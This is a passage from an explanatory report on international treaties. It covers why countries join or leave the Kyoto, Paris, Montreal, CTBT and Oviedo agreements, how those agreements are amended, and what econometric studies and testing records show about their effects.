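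Barrett points out that the Kyoto Protocol required very little of most of its 192 parties. China and India had no emissions targets, and Russia had more emissions allowances than it needed.

Real countries differ, and later economists have changed the model's assumptions. A 2013 study by Pavlova and de Zeeuw let both costs and benefits vary between countries. According to the survey in *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (2026), the study found that large treaties could be stable, but only if they included countries that suffer little from the damage and contribute little to reducing it. *A Dynamic Analysis of International Environmental Agreements under Partial Cooperation* (Colombo, Labrecciosa and Long, 2021) found that membership can also be large, and grow over time, if members cooperate only partly. These results weaken Barrett's conclusion but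 don't overturn it, since the larger treaties still tend to be less demanding.

### When one country can cause the whole harm

Barrett's model adds up every country's efforts, so if 100 countries contribute equally, one refusal removes a hundredth of the total. But if 99 countries stop a dangerous line of research and a pathogen escapes by accident in the hundredth, the others' restraint may have achieved almost nothing.

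Cooperation can be easier when a single refusal would make disaster certain. Suppose that each of 100 countries loses 3.5 units by holding back and 50 if the disaster happens. If the other 99 hold back, the last country loses 3.5 by joining them or 50 by refusing, so it will join. But if it expects another country to refuse, its own restraint would be wasted, so it will refuse too. Either everyone holds back or nobody does, and a treaty helps governments settle on the better outcome.

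Smallpox could be eradicated only if every country eliminated it. As long as the virus survived anywhere, every country had to keep vaccinating, and once the others had eliminated it, the last country gained by doing the same. Ruhr University Bochum's *Coordination vs. Voluntarism and Enforcement in Sustaining International Environmental Cooperation* (2021), a set of lecture slides on a paper by Barrett, treats the eradication as one of the two great successes of its kind, along with the protection of the ozone layer. But good incentives are not always enough. Barrett's *International Environmental Cooperation in the 21st Century* associates "weakest links" with failed states, which may want to eliminate a disease but be unable to.

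Dangerous research is rarely certain to cause disaster, and this changes the calculation. If continuing the work carries a 1 per cent chance of the disaster, the hundredth country faces an expected loss of 0.5, much less than the 3.5 it would lose by stopping. It will carry on, even though the expected loss to the world is 50. With these numbers, the country would join only if it put the chance above 7 per cent. A government that believes its laboratories are safe will refuse, and the others cannot easily prove it wrong.

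Barrett (2013) reaches a similar result about climate tipping points in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*. He starts from an experiment by Milinski and colleagues, in which six players each received €40 and could pay some of it into a common fund over ten rounds. If the fund reached €120, they kept whatever they had left. If not, each had a 90 per cent chance of losing that money. Only five of ten groups reached the target.

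Barrett blames the failures on a rule against communication and argues that a treaty would have worked. All six players could agree to pay €20 each and keep €20. If one withdrew, the other five would pay only €84 in total. The deserter could then pay the missing €36 and keep €4, or let everyone fall short and keep €4 on average. Both outcomes are worse than keeping €20 by staying in the treaty.

This works because every country knows where the threshold lies. When countries don't know, doing a little less makes catastrophe only slightly more likely, so each is tempted to leave the effort to others. Uncertainty about how bad the catastrophe would be does not have this effect, as long as countries expect it to be bad enough. Scientists seldom know in advance which experiment would cross the threshold, so fear of a catastrophe is probably a weaker reason to join a research treaty than it first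 appears.

### Drawing countries in

Governments can also change the incentives to join a treaty. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, bans trade between parties and non-parties in those chemicals and in products containing them, such as refrigerators. A country that stayed out would lose suppliers and customers. Negotiators also considered banning trade in products made with the chemicals but not containing them, but experts judged this impracticable. The threat of trade restrictions was enough, because every country eventually joined, and Barrett reported in 2008 that no party had yet had to impose them.

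A trade ban becomes stronger as membership grows. In the example of the 100 countries, suppose a country loses 0.1 for each trading partner cut off. A country that joins early loses trade with many outsiders. Once 63 countries have joined, each of the remaining 37 does better by joining than by staying out. The lecture slides on Barrett's later paper describe a tipping point of this kind. Such a tipping point suggests that the treaty should not take effect until enough countries have joined. The Montreal Protocol needed only 11 ratifications to enter into force, but they had to come from countries responsible for two thirds of the world's consumption of the chemicals.

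Ozone was a favourable case because the chemicals caused skin cancers and were fairly cheap to replace, and the companies that made them were well placed to sell the substitutes. Most industrial countries would have wanted to act even alone. Trade sanctions over climate change would have to cover far more of the economy, and Barrett warns that countries which thought the treaty unfair might retaliate. Sanctions can also hurt the countries that impose them. In the model in *Two Margins of Climate Cooperation* (2025), combining sanctions on outsiders with closer ties among members produces the largest stable group and the lowest emissions, but the benefits shrink when members bear half of the losses they inflict. In *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2019) find that linking trade to such a treaty at best creates another situation in which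 countries must coordinate.

Payments are a less hostile way to bring countries into a treaty. By July 2007, rich countries had contributed $2.27 billion to a fund that covers poorer countries' costs under the Montreal Protocol. In the model in *Climate Clubs, Participation and Efficiency*, voluntary payments from members to outsiders can bring at least half of all countries into a climate agreement, but getting every country in requires outsiders to commit money too. Someone also has to keep paying. Countries need separate incentives to join, remain and comply, according to a survey cited in *Long-Term Climate Treaties with a Refunding Club*. The club described in that paper is meant to provide all three by refunding money to members that cut their emissions. Kyoto's spare emission allowances for Russia were in effect a payment too, but a poor one, because selling them let other countries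 emit more.

An older treaty combined payments with trade restrictions. In 1911 the United States, Russia, Japan and Britain, acting for Canada, banned the hunting of fur seals at sea, where hunters failed to recover many of the seals they killed. The countries that owned the breeding islands shared their catch with those that gave up hunting at sea, and all four closed their ports and markets to skins taken in breach of the ban. The small number of countries also fits the model.

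Conditional entry demands less of governments than either remedy. If a treaty binds nobody until enough countries have ratified it, a government can ratify early without the risk of acting alone. In Barrett's example the right minimum is four, since each of the four then knows that the treaty fails without it. But other countries may not respond. European governments offered a joint carbon tax in 1992 and deep cuts at Kyoto in 1997, both on condition that other rich countries did the same. When the others refused, Europe dropped the tax and settled for a smaller cut.

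The CTBT takes conditional entry to the extreme by requiring every state on a named list to ratify. A condition that different combinations of countries could meet, such as a share of the world's reactors or of its most capable laboratories, would have protected early members without giving each named state a veto. Even a share can give one large country a veto, as Kyoto's did with Russia, so it is important to set the share low enough that the treaty can still take effect if one or two countries refuse.

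### What binds a country that never joins

A country outside a treaty still has duties under customary law, the rules that states follow because they believe the law requires it. One of the oldest is that a state must not let activities on its territory seriously harm other countries. In 1941 an arbitration tribunal applied this duty to fumes from a Canadian smelter that were damaging farms in Washington State.

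The International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, applied the duty to climate change in an advisory opinion on 23 July 2025. The General Assembly had requested the opinion in 2023, after a campaign led by Vanuatu. The judges held unanimously that every state must use the means at its disposal to prevent significant harm to the climate, and must cooperate with other states to do so. These duties bind even states that belong to no climate treaty. The court added that such a state may meet its duties by cooperating with the treaties' members. If it does not cooperate, it must show by other means that its policies are good enough.

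The standard is "due diligence", which concerns a government's conduct rather than whether harm occurred. A state can breach it by failing to regulate a private company, and must take more care when the risk is more serious. A state in breach has to stop, and may owe compensation if the victim can prove a sufficiently direct causal link between the breach and the harm. That link is hard to prove for greenhouse gases because they mix in the air. It might be easier to prove for a pathogen that investigators could trace to one laboratory, although the opinion did not deal with laboratories.

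Customary law sets no emissions figure, list of forbidden experiments or inspection timetable for a country outside a treaty. The opinion is not binding, though governments and national courts will find it hard to ignore. To sue over a breach, a country would also need the other side's consent to the court's jurisdiction, either in advance or for that case. The United States, China and Russia have given no general consent.

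## How the treaties are changed and how states leave them

Scientists first reported editing human embryos in 2015, eighteen years after the Oviedo Convention opened for signature. The drafters of any treaty about research will probably fail to foresee some development, so its members need a way to change the rules. They ordinarily do this by amendment, but an amendment usually binds only the countries that accept it and can take longer to ratify than the original treaty. Some treaties allow quicker methods, but these make it harder for a country to refuse a new rule.

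### Reviewing the Oviedo Convention

Article 32 required the convention's bioethics committee to examine the text within five years of its entry into force, and then at intervals the committee chooses. The committee has to consider new science but does not have to change anything. An amendment needs two thirds of the votes cast in the committee and then approval from the Committee of Ministers, which represents the member governments. According to the Council of Europe, an amendment takes effect once five parties have accepted it, and only for the parties that have done so.

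Every Council of Europe member, including those that never joined the convention, can vote in the committee on amendments. Britain and Germany can therefore help decide the wording of rules that do not bind them.

The committee began to re-examine Article 13, which bans heritable editing, in November 2020. By June 2021 it had decided not to change the article, according to the Council of Europe's *Abridged report* (2021). The committee's official explanation, a single sentence, was that it considered "the conditions were not met" for a change, given the technical, scientific and ethical issues, but it did not specify those conditions.

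One possible reason is that few governments felt an urgent need for a looser rule. Scientists broadly agreed that the technique was not yet safe enough to start a pregnancy. Schennach cites a 2020 survey of 96 countries with policies on editing embryos, eggs or sperm, in which 75 prohibited using edited ones to start a pregnancy and none explicitly permitted it. Another possible reason is that an amendment would have divided the parties, since those that rejected it would have kept the absolute ban while the others relaxed it.

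The committee issued clarifications instead, mainly on how the article applies to research. These needed no ratification, and the committee presented them to the Committee of Ministers for information in September 2022. *Genome Editing in Human Gametes and Embryos* describes them as an official interpretation of Article 13. That is a little strong for an addendum to a report that is not itself authoritative, but national regulators are unlikely to ignore the clarifications. Clarification can resolve an ambiguous word, but it could not have made an edited pregnancy lawful, because the article plainly forbids one.

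Governments can also add a protocol. The cloning protocol opened for signature in January 1998, less than a year after scientists announced the birth of Dolly, the cloned sheep. A protocol is supposed to develop the convention's principles in a specific field, so it is better suited to adding a restriction than to removing one.

### A new amendment for every round of Kyoto targets

Kyoto's original targets expired at the end of 2012, and setting new ones required an amendment. Under Article 20, the parties could adopt an amendment by a three-quarters vote if they failed to reach consensus, but it took effect only after three quarters of them had formally accepted it. A country's target could not change without its written consent, according to the Centre for International Law's *1997 Kyoto Protocol to the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change* (1997).

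Amending the Kyoto Protocol was slow even when nobody objected. In 2006 the parties adopted an amendment to give Belarus an emissions target, which it wanted, but six years later the amendment was still not in force.

The parties to the Kyoto Protocol adopted the Doha Amendment on 8 December 2012, just over three weeks before its targets were due to begin. The targets covered 2013 to 2020 and were meant to bring the combined emissions of the countries concerned at least 18 per cent below 1990 levels. The amendment also added a seventh gas, nitrogen trifluoride. It needed 144 acceptances, according to the UNFCCC, and collecting them took almost eight years. Jamaica and Nigeria provided the last two in early October 2020, and Nigeria ratified only hours before the deadline, according to Climate Home News' *Nigeria, Jamaica bring closure to the Kyoto Protocol era, in last-minute dash* (2020).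 The amendment entered into force on 31 December 2020, the last day of the period it governed.

Most of the countries that had not accepted the amendment were developing countries without targets, which had nothing to lose by accepting it but little reason to hurry. The drafters could have avoided much of the delay by counting only acceptances from countries that would have targets.

Governments could apply the Doha Amendment provisionally while they waited, and Climate Home News considered its final entry into force mostly symbolic. But the delay made one useful reform unusable. The amendment let a country tighten its own target by announcing the change, which would take effect the following 1 January unless more than three quarters of the parties voting objected. The first 1 January after the amendment entered into force was in 2021, when the targets had already expired.

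Because targets under the Kyoto Protocol were temporary, countries could also decline new ones without withdrawing. Japan, Russia and New Zealand all remained parties. Japan and Russia wrote in December 2010 that they would not take on targets for a second period, and New Zealand set its 2020 target under the UNFCCC rather than under the protocol.

### One vote against a CTBT amendment

The CTBT will be harder still to amend once it is in force. Article VII requires a majority of all parties to vote for an amendment and none to vote against it. The amendment binds all parties, including any that abstained, once every country that voted for it has ratified it.

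Any single party to the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty can block an amendment. This rule protects the ban from countries that might later want to permit small tests, but it also makes the treaty's weaknesses harder to fix. One party could block a definition of "nuclear explosion" or a reduction in the number of votes needed to approve an inspection. Governments also cannot use Article VII to remove the condition that 44 named states must ratify before the treaty takes effect, because only parties can vote on amendments, and only once the treaty is in force.

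### Changes that bind without ratification

The CTBT has an easier procedure for changing technical details. If a monitoring station has to move, for example, the Executive Council can recommend a change to the list of stations. The change is approved unless a party objects within 90 days, and it binds all parties 180 days after the organisation announces the approval. If a party objects, the Conference of all parties decides. Parties cannot use this procedure to change the rules for inspections.

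The Kyoto Protocol had a similar shortcut for technical annexes. A new annex would bind every party after six months, except those that refused it in writing. But the shortcut did not cover the protocol's two most important annexes, which listed the gases and the national targets. Governments let changes take effect without their fresh consent only where the changes were unlikely to burden them much.

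The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer goes much further, because it can bind parties to changes they voted against. Its parties can make an "adjustment", which changes how much of a listed chemical countries may produce or consume and by when. The *Montreal Protocol* requires them to try to reach consensus first, but lets them decide by a two-thirds vote if that fails. The adjustment binds all parties, normally six months after they receive formal notice of it.

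Governments have used this power to tighten the rules quickly. In 1987 they had agreed only to halve their use of the main ozone-destroying chemicals (CFCs). In 1990 they decided to end it by 2000, and in 1992 industrialised countries brought their deadline forward to 1996. The UN environment programme's list, *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol*, shows further rounds in 1995 and 1997. Under a system like Kyoto's, governments might still have been collecting signatures for the first of these changes when the second was due.

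The drawback is that a country can acquire a duty that its government opposed and its parliament never approved. An industrialised country's parliament that approved the protocol in 1988 voted for a cut of half, but in 1992 the parties decided that the country must stop almost entirely by 1996. The parliament had also accepted the adjustment procedure, which was in the text from the start, and defenders can cite this as consent. It is weaker consent than agreeing to a particular limit, especially when nobody knows how far the limit will move.

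Two safeguards made this easier to accept. First, the two-thirds vote must include a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the others. An earlier rule instead required the countries in favour to account for at least half of the parties' total consumption, as the text published by UNEP shows. Second, adjustments apply only to chemicals already on the list. Hydrofluorocarbons, a group of refrigerants that warm the climate, were not on it, so when governments decided in 2016 to phase them down, they needed an amendment, which each country could decline.

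### What it takes to leave

A country that dislikes the rules, old or new, can usually withdraw.

| Treaty | Earliest notice | Length of notice | Reasons required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oviedo Convention | Any time | Three months, then until the first of the next month | None |
| Kyoto Protocol | Three years after the protocol begins to bind the country | One year | None |
| Paris Agreement | Three years after the agreement begins to bind the country | One year | None |
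| Montreal Protocol | Four years after taking on the first limits | One year | None |
| CTBT | Any time once the treaty is in force | Six months | A statement of the "extraordinary events" that have jeopardised the country's supreme interests |

The Montreal Protocol's notice period for withdrawal is longer than the six months an adjustment usually takes to become binding. A country that gives notice as soon as it loses a vote on an adjustment will therefore normally have to obey the new limit for about half a year before it leaves.

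The CTBT's requirement for reasons comes from older arms-control treaties. It has not been much of an obstacle, because the country that wants to leave decides whether its own reasons are good enough. North Korea used a similar clause to announce its withdrawal from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1993, changed its mind before the notice expired, and withdrew again in 2003. It blamed hostile American policy and a resolution by the International Atomic Energy Agency (Finke 2026, *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*). Many countries do not recognise the withdrawal, but their objections did not stop North Korea from testing a bomb in 2006. A statement of reasons does at least give other governments something to answer during the notice period.

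Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, withdrawal ends a country's future duties but does not cancel those it has already incurred. None of the treaties in the table adds much to this rule. Governments can write longer-lasting duties into a treaty, as they did in the Energy Charter Treaty, which protects foreign investors in energy and continues to cover existing investments for twenty years after a country leaves.

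### Canada leaves Kyoto

Canada ratified the Kyoto Protocol in 2002 under a Liberal government. Its emissions allowance for 2008 to 2012 averaged about 560 million tonnes a year, but the country was emitting about 700 million. On 12 December 2011 the Conservative environment minister, Peter Kent, announced that Canada would withdraw. He said compliance would cost about C$14 billion and that a protocol without targets for the United States and China could not work.

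The United Nations received Canada's notice on 15 December 2011, and the withdrawal took effect exactly a year later, according to a note in the United Nations' *Doha Amendment to the Kyoto Protocol* (2012). Canada therefore left sixteen days before the first commitment period ended on 31 December 2012, and never had to make up its shortfall in emission units. Had it given notice three weeks later, it would have been a party for all five years, and other governments could have argued that it still owed those units. The protocol's drafters could have prevented this by delaying any withdrawal until the end of a commitment period.

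Kent's figure of C$14 billion probably exaggerated the cost. Canada was on course to exceed its target by roughly 700 million tonnes, so the figure works out to about C$20 a tonne. The price of units from Kyoto projects was already falling, and Ukraine alone ended the period with a surplus of about 2 billion units. Canada had until November 2015 to buy the units it needed and might have paid far less. But its government had never wanted the target and was unlikely to spend even a small sum on surplus Ukrainian units.

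Daniel Turp, a law professor and former member of parliament, went to court to stop Canada's withdrawal from the Kyoto Protocol, because a 2007 statute required the government to implement it. He lost in July 2012, when the judge held that the government could leave a treaty without asking Parliament. Canada is still the only country to have left the protocol.

### Russia takes back its ratification

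Russia ratified the CTBT in 2000. On 5 October 2023 President Putin suggested that Russia could revoke its ratification, since the United States had never ratified the treaty. Both houses of parliament approved the revocation by the end of the month with no votes against, and Putin signed the law on 2 November.

Russia took back its ratification of the CTBT in four weeks. A state can generally do this before a treaty enters into force. Because the CTBT was not in force, its exit clause did not apply, and Russia did not have to give six months' notice or a statement of extraordinary events.

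Russia remained a signatory, kept its seat in the CTBTO, said it would keep operating its monitoring stations, and promised not to test unless the United States did. The practical loss was therefore small at first. Of the 44 states that must ratify the treaty before it can enter into force, Russia became the ninth whose ratification is missing, and it gave up some of its standing to criticise the other eight.

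By late 2026 Russia had not reversed the decision, though it still took part in the CTBTO's work. Like the United States, it is a signatory with a limited duty not to defeat the treaty's purpose. That duty may not restrain either country much in a crisis. After President Trump announced in October 2025 that the United States would carry out tests, Putin told officials to prepare proposals on whether Russia should get ready to test too.

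### The United States and the climate agreements

The United States signed the Kyoto Protocol but did not ratify it, so it never had to withdraw. It has since left the Paris Agreement twice and is the only country to have left it, according to Finke.

President Trump announced the first US withdrawal from the Paris Agreement in June 2017. The agreement did not allow notice of withdrawal until 4 November 2019, three years after it entered into force, and withdrawal took effect a year after notice. The United States formally left on 4 November 2020, the day after the presidential election that Trump lost. President Biden applied to rejoin on his first day in office, and the United States became a party again thirty days later, after 107 days outside the agreement.

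The second withdrawal was faster because the three-year bar on giving notice had expired. Trump ordered it on 20 January 2025, the United Nations received the notice a week later, and the United States left on 27 January 2026.

On 7 January 2026 Trump also ordered withdrawal from the UNFCCC, the 1992 convention on which both Kyoto and Paris depend. Leaving the convention also takes a year from formal notice, so the United States cannot be out before January 2027. In December 2026 it is outside the Paris Agreement but still a party to the UNFCCC.

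Leaving the UNFCCC could have longer effects than leaving the Paris Agreement, because only members of the convention can belong to Paris. A later president who wanted to return to Paris would have to rejoin the convention first. In practice, a president can start withdrawing from the convention alone, but joining it required the support of two thirds of senators. The Senate approved it in 1992, and American lawyers disagree about whether that approval would still count or the Senate would have to vote again.

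The delay in 2017 kept the United States formally in the Paris Agreement for almost all of Trump's first term, but it had little effect on policy. His administration said at once that it would stop carrying out the agreement. Since Paris does not oblige a country to meet its own target, the United States had few duties to fulfil during the notice period.

### Easy exit, hard exit and the length of a project

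An easy exit helps persuade governments to join. Few people can predict what a field of research will look like in ten years, and a government that knows it can leave takes a smaller risk by signing. Finke adds that a state with too little freedom under a treaty is more likely to violate it. That is a good argument when cheating is hard to detect, because the other countries may go on restricting their own research for nothing, while an open withdrawal would at least warn them.

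A country that closes a laboratory or stops testing loses skilled staff and years of experience, and it will be reluctant to do so if a rival can leave the treaty and resume work within months. Some treaties therefore make leaving difficult. Under the 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, a withdrawing country that is in an armed conflict remains bound until the conflict ends. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights has no exit clause, and when North Korea tried to leave it in 1997, the United Nations replied that it could not do so without every other party's consent. No nuclear-armed state has joined the 2017 treaty. Its strict exit terms would not have helped to attract one, but they are hardly the main reason.

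A sensible notice period depends on how long the forbidden project takes. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the size of warships, and any member could end it for everyone by giving two years' notice. Battleships took three years or more to build. Even if a country prepared its designs in advance, its rivals had about five years between the notice and the first new ship, which was enough time to build their own.

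Research can be much quicker. Suppose an experiment takes two months and the treaty requires three months' notice, as the Oviedo Convention does. If the government obeys the treaty until its withdrawal takes effect, the other members have five months' warning before the experiment is finished. If it secretly starts the experiment on the day it gives notice, they have only two months, and the work is finished while the treaty still binds the country. Both periods are shorter than the roughly 35 weeks that Kyoto's enforcement procedure would have needed to reach a ruling.

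A longer notice period would not solve this by itself, because a government willing to cheat could still start early. Inspectors would also need to watch a country more closely once it gives notice, and perhaps keep some access after it leaves. The treaty could also forbid preparations. The CTBT bans nuclear explosions but not preparations for them, so a departing country could spend its six months' notice digging a tunnel and installing instruments, then test on the day its withdrawal took effect.

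A long notice period could also hold honest members back while another country races ahead. If that country is a party to the treaty, a serious breach can entitle the other parties to suspend it under the Vienna Convention. The Convention offers no such remedy against a country that never joined, which is the case Finke had in mind when recommending only four months' notice for a treaty limiting AI.

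## What the treaties have changed in practice

A country can comply with a treaty by doing what it would have done anyway. Russia, for example, had no cuts to make under Kyoto. A treaty's effect is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. Researchers can't observe what would have happened, so they have to estimate it.

The main obstacle to measuring a treaty's effect is that countries choose which treaties to join, and those most willing to follow a rule are the most likely to accept it. In the 2000s, political scientists debated this problem in the case of an International Monetary Fund rule against restricting payments for trade. Beth Simmons found that accepting the rule changed what governments did. Jana von Stein replied that much of the apparent effect came from the kind of country that accepted it. *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*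 (2005) responds to von Stein by matching countries that were otherwise alike, and finds an effect close to the one Simmons had reported. It attributes most of the disagreement to the choice of statistical model. Research on Kyoto has faced the same problem of separating the treaty's effect from differences between the countries that joined and those that didn't.

### A target met with room to spare

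On paper, all 36 countries that took full part in the Kyoto Protocol's first commitment period complied. *Compliance of the Parties to the Kyoto Protocol in the first commitment period* (Shishlov, Morel and Bellassen, 2016) reviews their final accounts. Only nine countries emitted more than their targets allowed, and all nine made up the difference with emissions units from abroad. Together, the 36 countries emitted 2.4 billion tonnes a year less than their combined target allowed.

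Most of that margin had little to do with climate policy. Shishlov and colleagues attribute 2.2 billion tonnes a year to "hot air", the surplus allowances of formerly communist countries. Generous rules on counting forests and farmland accounted for another 0.4 billion. Together, the two slightly exceed the whole margin. Full participation by the United States and Canada would have reduced it by about 1 billion tonnes. Shishlov and colleagues point out that the group would still have met its target after correcting for any one of these factors, but this mostly shows how loose the target was. They did not measure the effect of national climate policies.

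The timing also makes it hard to credit the protocol with the fall in emissions. Climate Foresight's *Success or failure?* reports that by 1994, three years before the Kyoto conference, emissions in the countries concerned were already 11.2 per cent below the 1990 level. That was about twice the cut they later promised. The 2008 financial crisis then lowered emissions again just as the first commitment period began.

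The second period, from 2013 to 2020, has the same problem. UN Climate Change's *Emission Reductions under the Kyoto Protocol Pave the Way for Increased Ambition* (2024) reports that participating countries' emissions averaged 22 per cent below 1990 levels and calls this a significant step forward. But Japan, Russia and Canada had no targets by then, so those remaining were largely European countries that wanted to cut emissions anyway.

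Global emissions rose 44 per cent between 1997 and 2012, but most of the growth came from developing countries, for which the Kyoto Protocol set no targets. The protocol was too narrow to control global emissions. Critics sometimes mistake the global rise for evidence that the targets failed in the countries that had them.

### What emissions would have been without Kyoto

Aichele and Felbermayr (2011), in *Kyoto and the Carbon Footprint of Nations*, made the first statistical estimate of the Kyoto Protocol's effect from actual emissions. They studied 40 countries that produced over 80 per cent of the world's carbon dioxide, comparing average emissions in 1997–2000, before most countries ratified, with those in 2004–07.

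Their method, known as difference-in-differences, compares the change in one group with the change in another. Suppose emissions rose by 3 per cent in countries with targets and by 10 per cent in countries without them. The estimated effect of Kyoto would be a reduction of 7 percentage points, assuming that emissions in both groups would otherwise have changed by the same percentage.

Countries with targets might already have been greener, so the two economists also estimated Kyoto's effect using membership of the International Criminal Court, which tries people for war crimes and genocide. Countries that joined the court were also likely to accept Kyoto targets, but joining a court does not change how a country generates electricity. If emissions fell in member countries relative to others, Kyoto would be the likely cause. However, the court's members could differ from other countries in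 other ways that affect emissions, which weakens this inference. Many are in Europe, where emissions were growing slowly for several reasons.

Aichele and Felbermayr found that Kyoto had reduced emissions inside the committed countries by about 7 per cent. They found no reduction in those countries' carbon footprints, which count the emissions from everything residents consume, wherever it was made. A country that closes a steelworks and imports the steel lowers its official emissions but not its footprint. Net imports of carbon, as a share of domestic emissions, rose by about 17 percentage points. If this is right, Kyoto moved emissions abroad without reducing the total.

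The finding about imports calls for some caution. Trade in goods that take a lot of carbon to make began to grow quickly in 2002, when most of the committed countries ratified Kyoto, but that was also China's first year in the World Trade Organization. If European countries increased their purchases from China more than others did, an effect of trade policy could be wrongly attributed to Kyoto. The data also stop in 2007, a year before the targets began to apply, so the study can only have detected the effects of what governments did in advance.

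Almer and Winkler (2015), in *Analysing the Effectiveness of International Environmental Policies*, think the 7 per cent is not a real effect of the treaty. They show that before 1997, emissions were already fairly stable in countries with targets and rising in countries without them. If one group's emissions are flat and the other's grow by 3 per cent a year, a gap of over 20 per cent opens in seven years even without a treaty. Researchers can adjust for income and population, but Almer and Winkler found that the apparent effect vanished once they balanced the earlier trends between the two groups.

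They used a method called synthetic control, which builds an artificial twin for each country. A computer looks for a weighted average of places without targets that matches the country's past emissions and economic growth as closely as possible:

effect in a given year = actual emissions − weighted average of emissions in the comparison places.

The weights cannot be negative and must add up to one. A synthetic Germany might, for instance, be 40 per cent Ohio, 35 per cent Pennsylvania and 25 per cent Illinois. If that mixture's emissions closely matched Germany's for years before the treaty and then rose above them, the gap would be the treaty's estimated effect.

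American states are a good comparison group because they are industrialised and had no Kyoto targets. Developing countries are a worse one, partly because rich countries could pay for emission cuts there and count them towards their own targets, so Kyoto may have changed emissions there too. Almer and Winkler used both groups to study 15 Western countries, dating the treaty's start from its adoption, each country's ratification and its entry into force. They found no lasting, statistically significant effect in any of the countries. The method can detect a large shock, since it picked up the effect of the Soviet collapse on Poland's emissions. The published version, *Analyzing the effectiveness of international environmental policies* (2017), reports "very little evidence" of a reduction among the major emitters.

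These comparisons could still have missed a smaller effect. A cold winter or a few factory closures can shift one country's emissions by several per cent, and no artificial twin matches a country exactly. Maamoun (2019), in *The Kyoto protocol: Empirical evidence of a hidden success*, therefore used a version of synthetic control that estimates one average effect for all the ratifying countries. By this estimate, their emissions were about 7 per cent lower than they would have been without Kyoto.

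In an interview for Climate Foresight's *Yes, it was a success*, Maamoun attributes the different result to the treaty being collective, with each country acting because the others do. Another reason is statistical, since averaging over many countries reduces the error. If the estimate for a single country is typically wrong by 10 points, an effect of 7 points cannot be told apart from error. Averaged over 30 countries, the typical error falls to about 2 points (10 divided by the square root of 30), and an effect of 7 is clear. But the error falls this much only if the countries' errors are unrelated. If all the countries with targets were switching from coal to gas for reasons other than the treaty, averaging would not remove that error and would make the result look more certain than it is.

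A later conference paper, *Collective Reciprocity and the Failure of Climate Change Mitigation Treaties*, tests this possibility with the same group method. Wealth and democracy predict quite well which countries took on Kyoto targets, and rich democracies may cut emissions for other reasons, such as cleaner air. Without adjusting for these differences, the paper finds that Kyoto lowered emissions by 25 per cent of their 1990 level. With the adjustment, it estimates an increase of about 1 per cent, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The paper also counts Canada as a participant that failed to comply, whereas Maamoun left it out of the group because it withdrew. Leaving out a country that greatly overshot its target probably makes the treaty look somewhat better.

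The paper's margin of error is too wide to support its conclusion that Kyoto did not lower emissions. The adjusted estimate could be wrong by about 17 percentage points in either direction, so it is compatible with Maamoun's 7 per cent reduction and with a considerably larger one.

| Study | What it compared | Estimated effect of Kyoto |
|---|---|---|
| Aichele and Felbermayr | Changes in countries with and without targets | 7 per cent lower emissions at home, no change in footprints |
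| Almer and Winkler | Each country with its own artificial twin | Very little evidence of any reduction |
| Maamoun | Ratifying countries as a group with an artificial group | 7 per cent lower emissions |
| *Collective Reciprocity* | The same, adjusted for wealth and democracy | None detected, with a wide margin of error |

The studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Most of the results would fit an emissions reduction of a few per cent inside the committed countries, and imports may have cancelled some or all of it. Winkler likewise writes in Climate Foresight that even the favourable papers find fairly small gains. None of the methods can measure benefits that spread to every country, such as greater public awareness, because that would require, as Almer and Winkler remark, a second Earth without the protocol.

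It is also unclear how much the legal form of the targets mattered. De Silva and Tenreyro (2021), in *Climate-Change Pledges, Actions and Outcomes*, found significant emissions reductions among countries that signed either Kyoto or the 2009 Copenhagen Accord, compared with those that signed neither. The Copenhagen pledges were not legally binding. This could mean that voluntary pledges can also reduce emissions, or that governments already planning cuts are willing to sign either kind of agreement.

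### Nuclear tests before and after 1996

The record on nuclear testing looks much more impressive. The figures below use the Arms Control Association's tally, which counts several bombs exploded together as one test.

| Period | Tests | Average rate |
|---|---|---|
| July 1945 to 1989 | About 1,990 | 45 a year |
| 1990 to 1992 | 40 | 13 a year |
| 1993 to September 1996 | 13 | 3 or 4 a year |
| Since September 1996 | 10 | One every three years |

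Of the last ten nuclear tests, India and Pakistan each carried out two in May 1998, and North Korea carried out the other six. No country that signed the CTBT has openly tested since signing, although the United States accuses Russia and China of very small secret tests.

Most of the fall in nuclear testing came before the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. The Soviet Union conducted its last test in October 1990 and announced a moratorium a year later. France suspended testing in April 1992. The United States Congress imposed a moratorium that autumn, which also stopped Britain, because British bombs were tested in Nevada. The Cold War was ending, and after hundreds of tests the older nuclear powers had less to learn from another one. The moratoria helped to produce the treaty, so they cannot be counted among its effects.

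The behaviour of France and China is better evidence that the treaty mattered. In June 1995 President Chirac announced that France would resume testing for a final series and then sign. It carried out six tests in the Pacific, despite worldwide protests, and stopped in January 1996. China continued testing during the negotiations and announced a moratorium after its last test, on 29 July 1996, less than two months before the treaty opened for signature. The prospect of a treaty seems to have brought some tests forward and then ended them, since governments that expected to ignore the ban would have had little reason to hurry.

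Earlier moratoria did not last. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing in November 1958 while they negotiated, but the Soviet Union resumed in September 1961, and countries carried out 178 tests in 1962, the most in any year. The Soviet Union stopped alone in 1985, but the United States kept testing, and the Soviet Union resumed after about a year and a half. The present pause among the older nuclear powers has lasted thirty years. The treaty may have helped by giving governments a shared promise that would be embarrassing to break and a monitoring network that would make a sizeable test hard to hide. Computer simulation and the experiments that the treaty permits have also reduced the need to test, and nobody can separate the effects of these causes with so few countries to compare.

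The pause in nuclear testing has become less secure since late 2025, when, as Lederer recounts, the United States and Russia threatened to resume testing. President Trump said that other countries were already testing, and President Putin was responding to Trump, so each threat depended on what the other side was doing. The 1958 moratorium failed in roughly the same way, but as of August 2026 neither government had carried out its recent threat.

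### Heritable editing inside and outside the convention

The Oviedo Convention is the hardest of the three to evaluate because there is almost nothing to count. The 2020 survey that Schennach cites found that 75 countries prohibited pregnancies with genome-edited embryos, but the convention has only about 30 parties. Even if all of them were among the 75, at least 45 other countries had adopted the same prohibition without joining.

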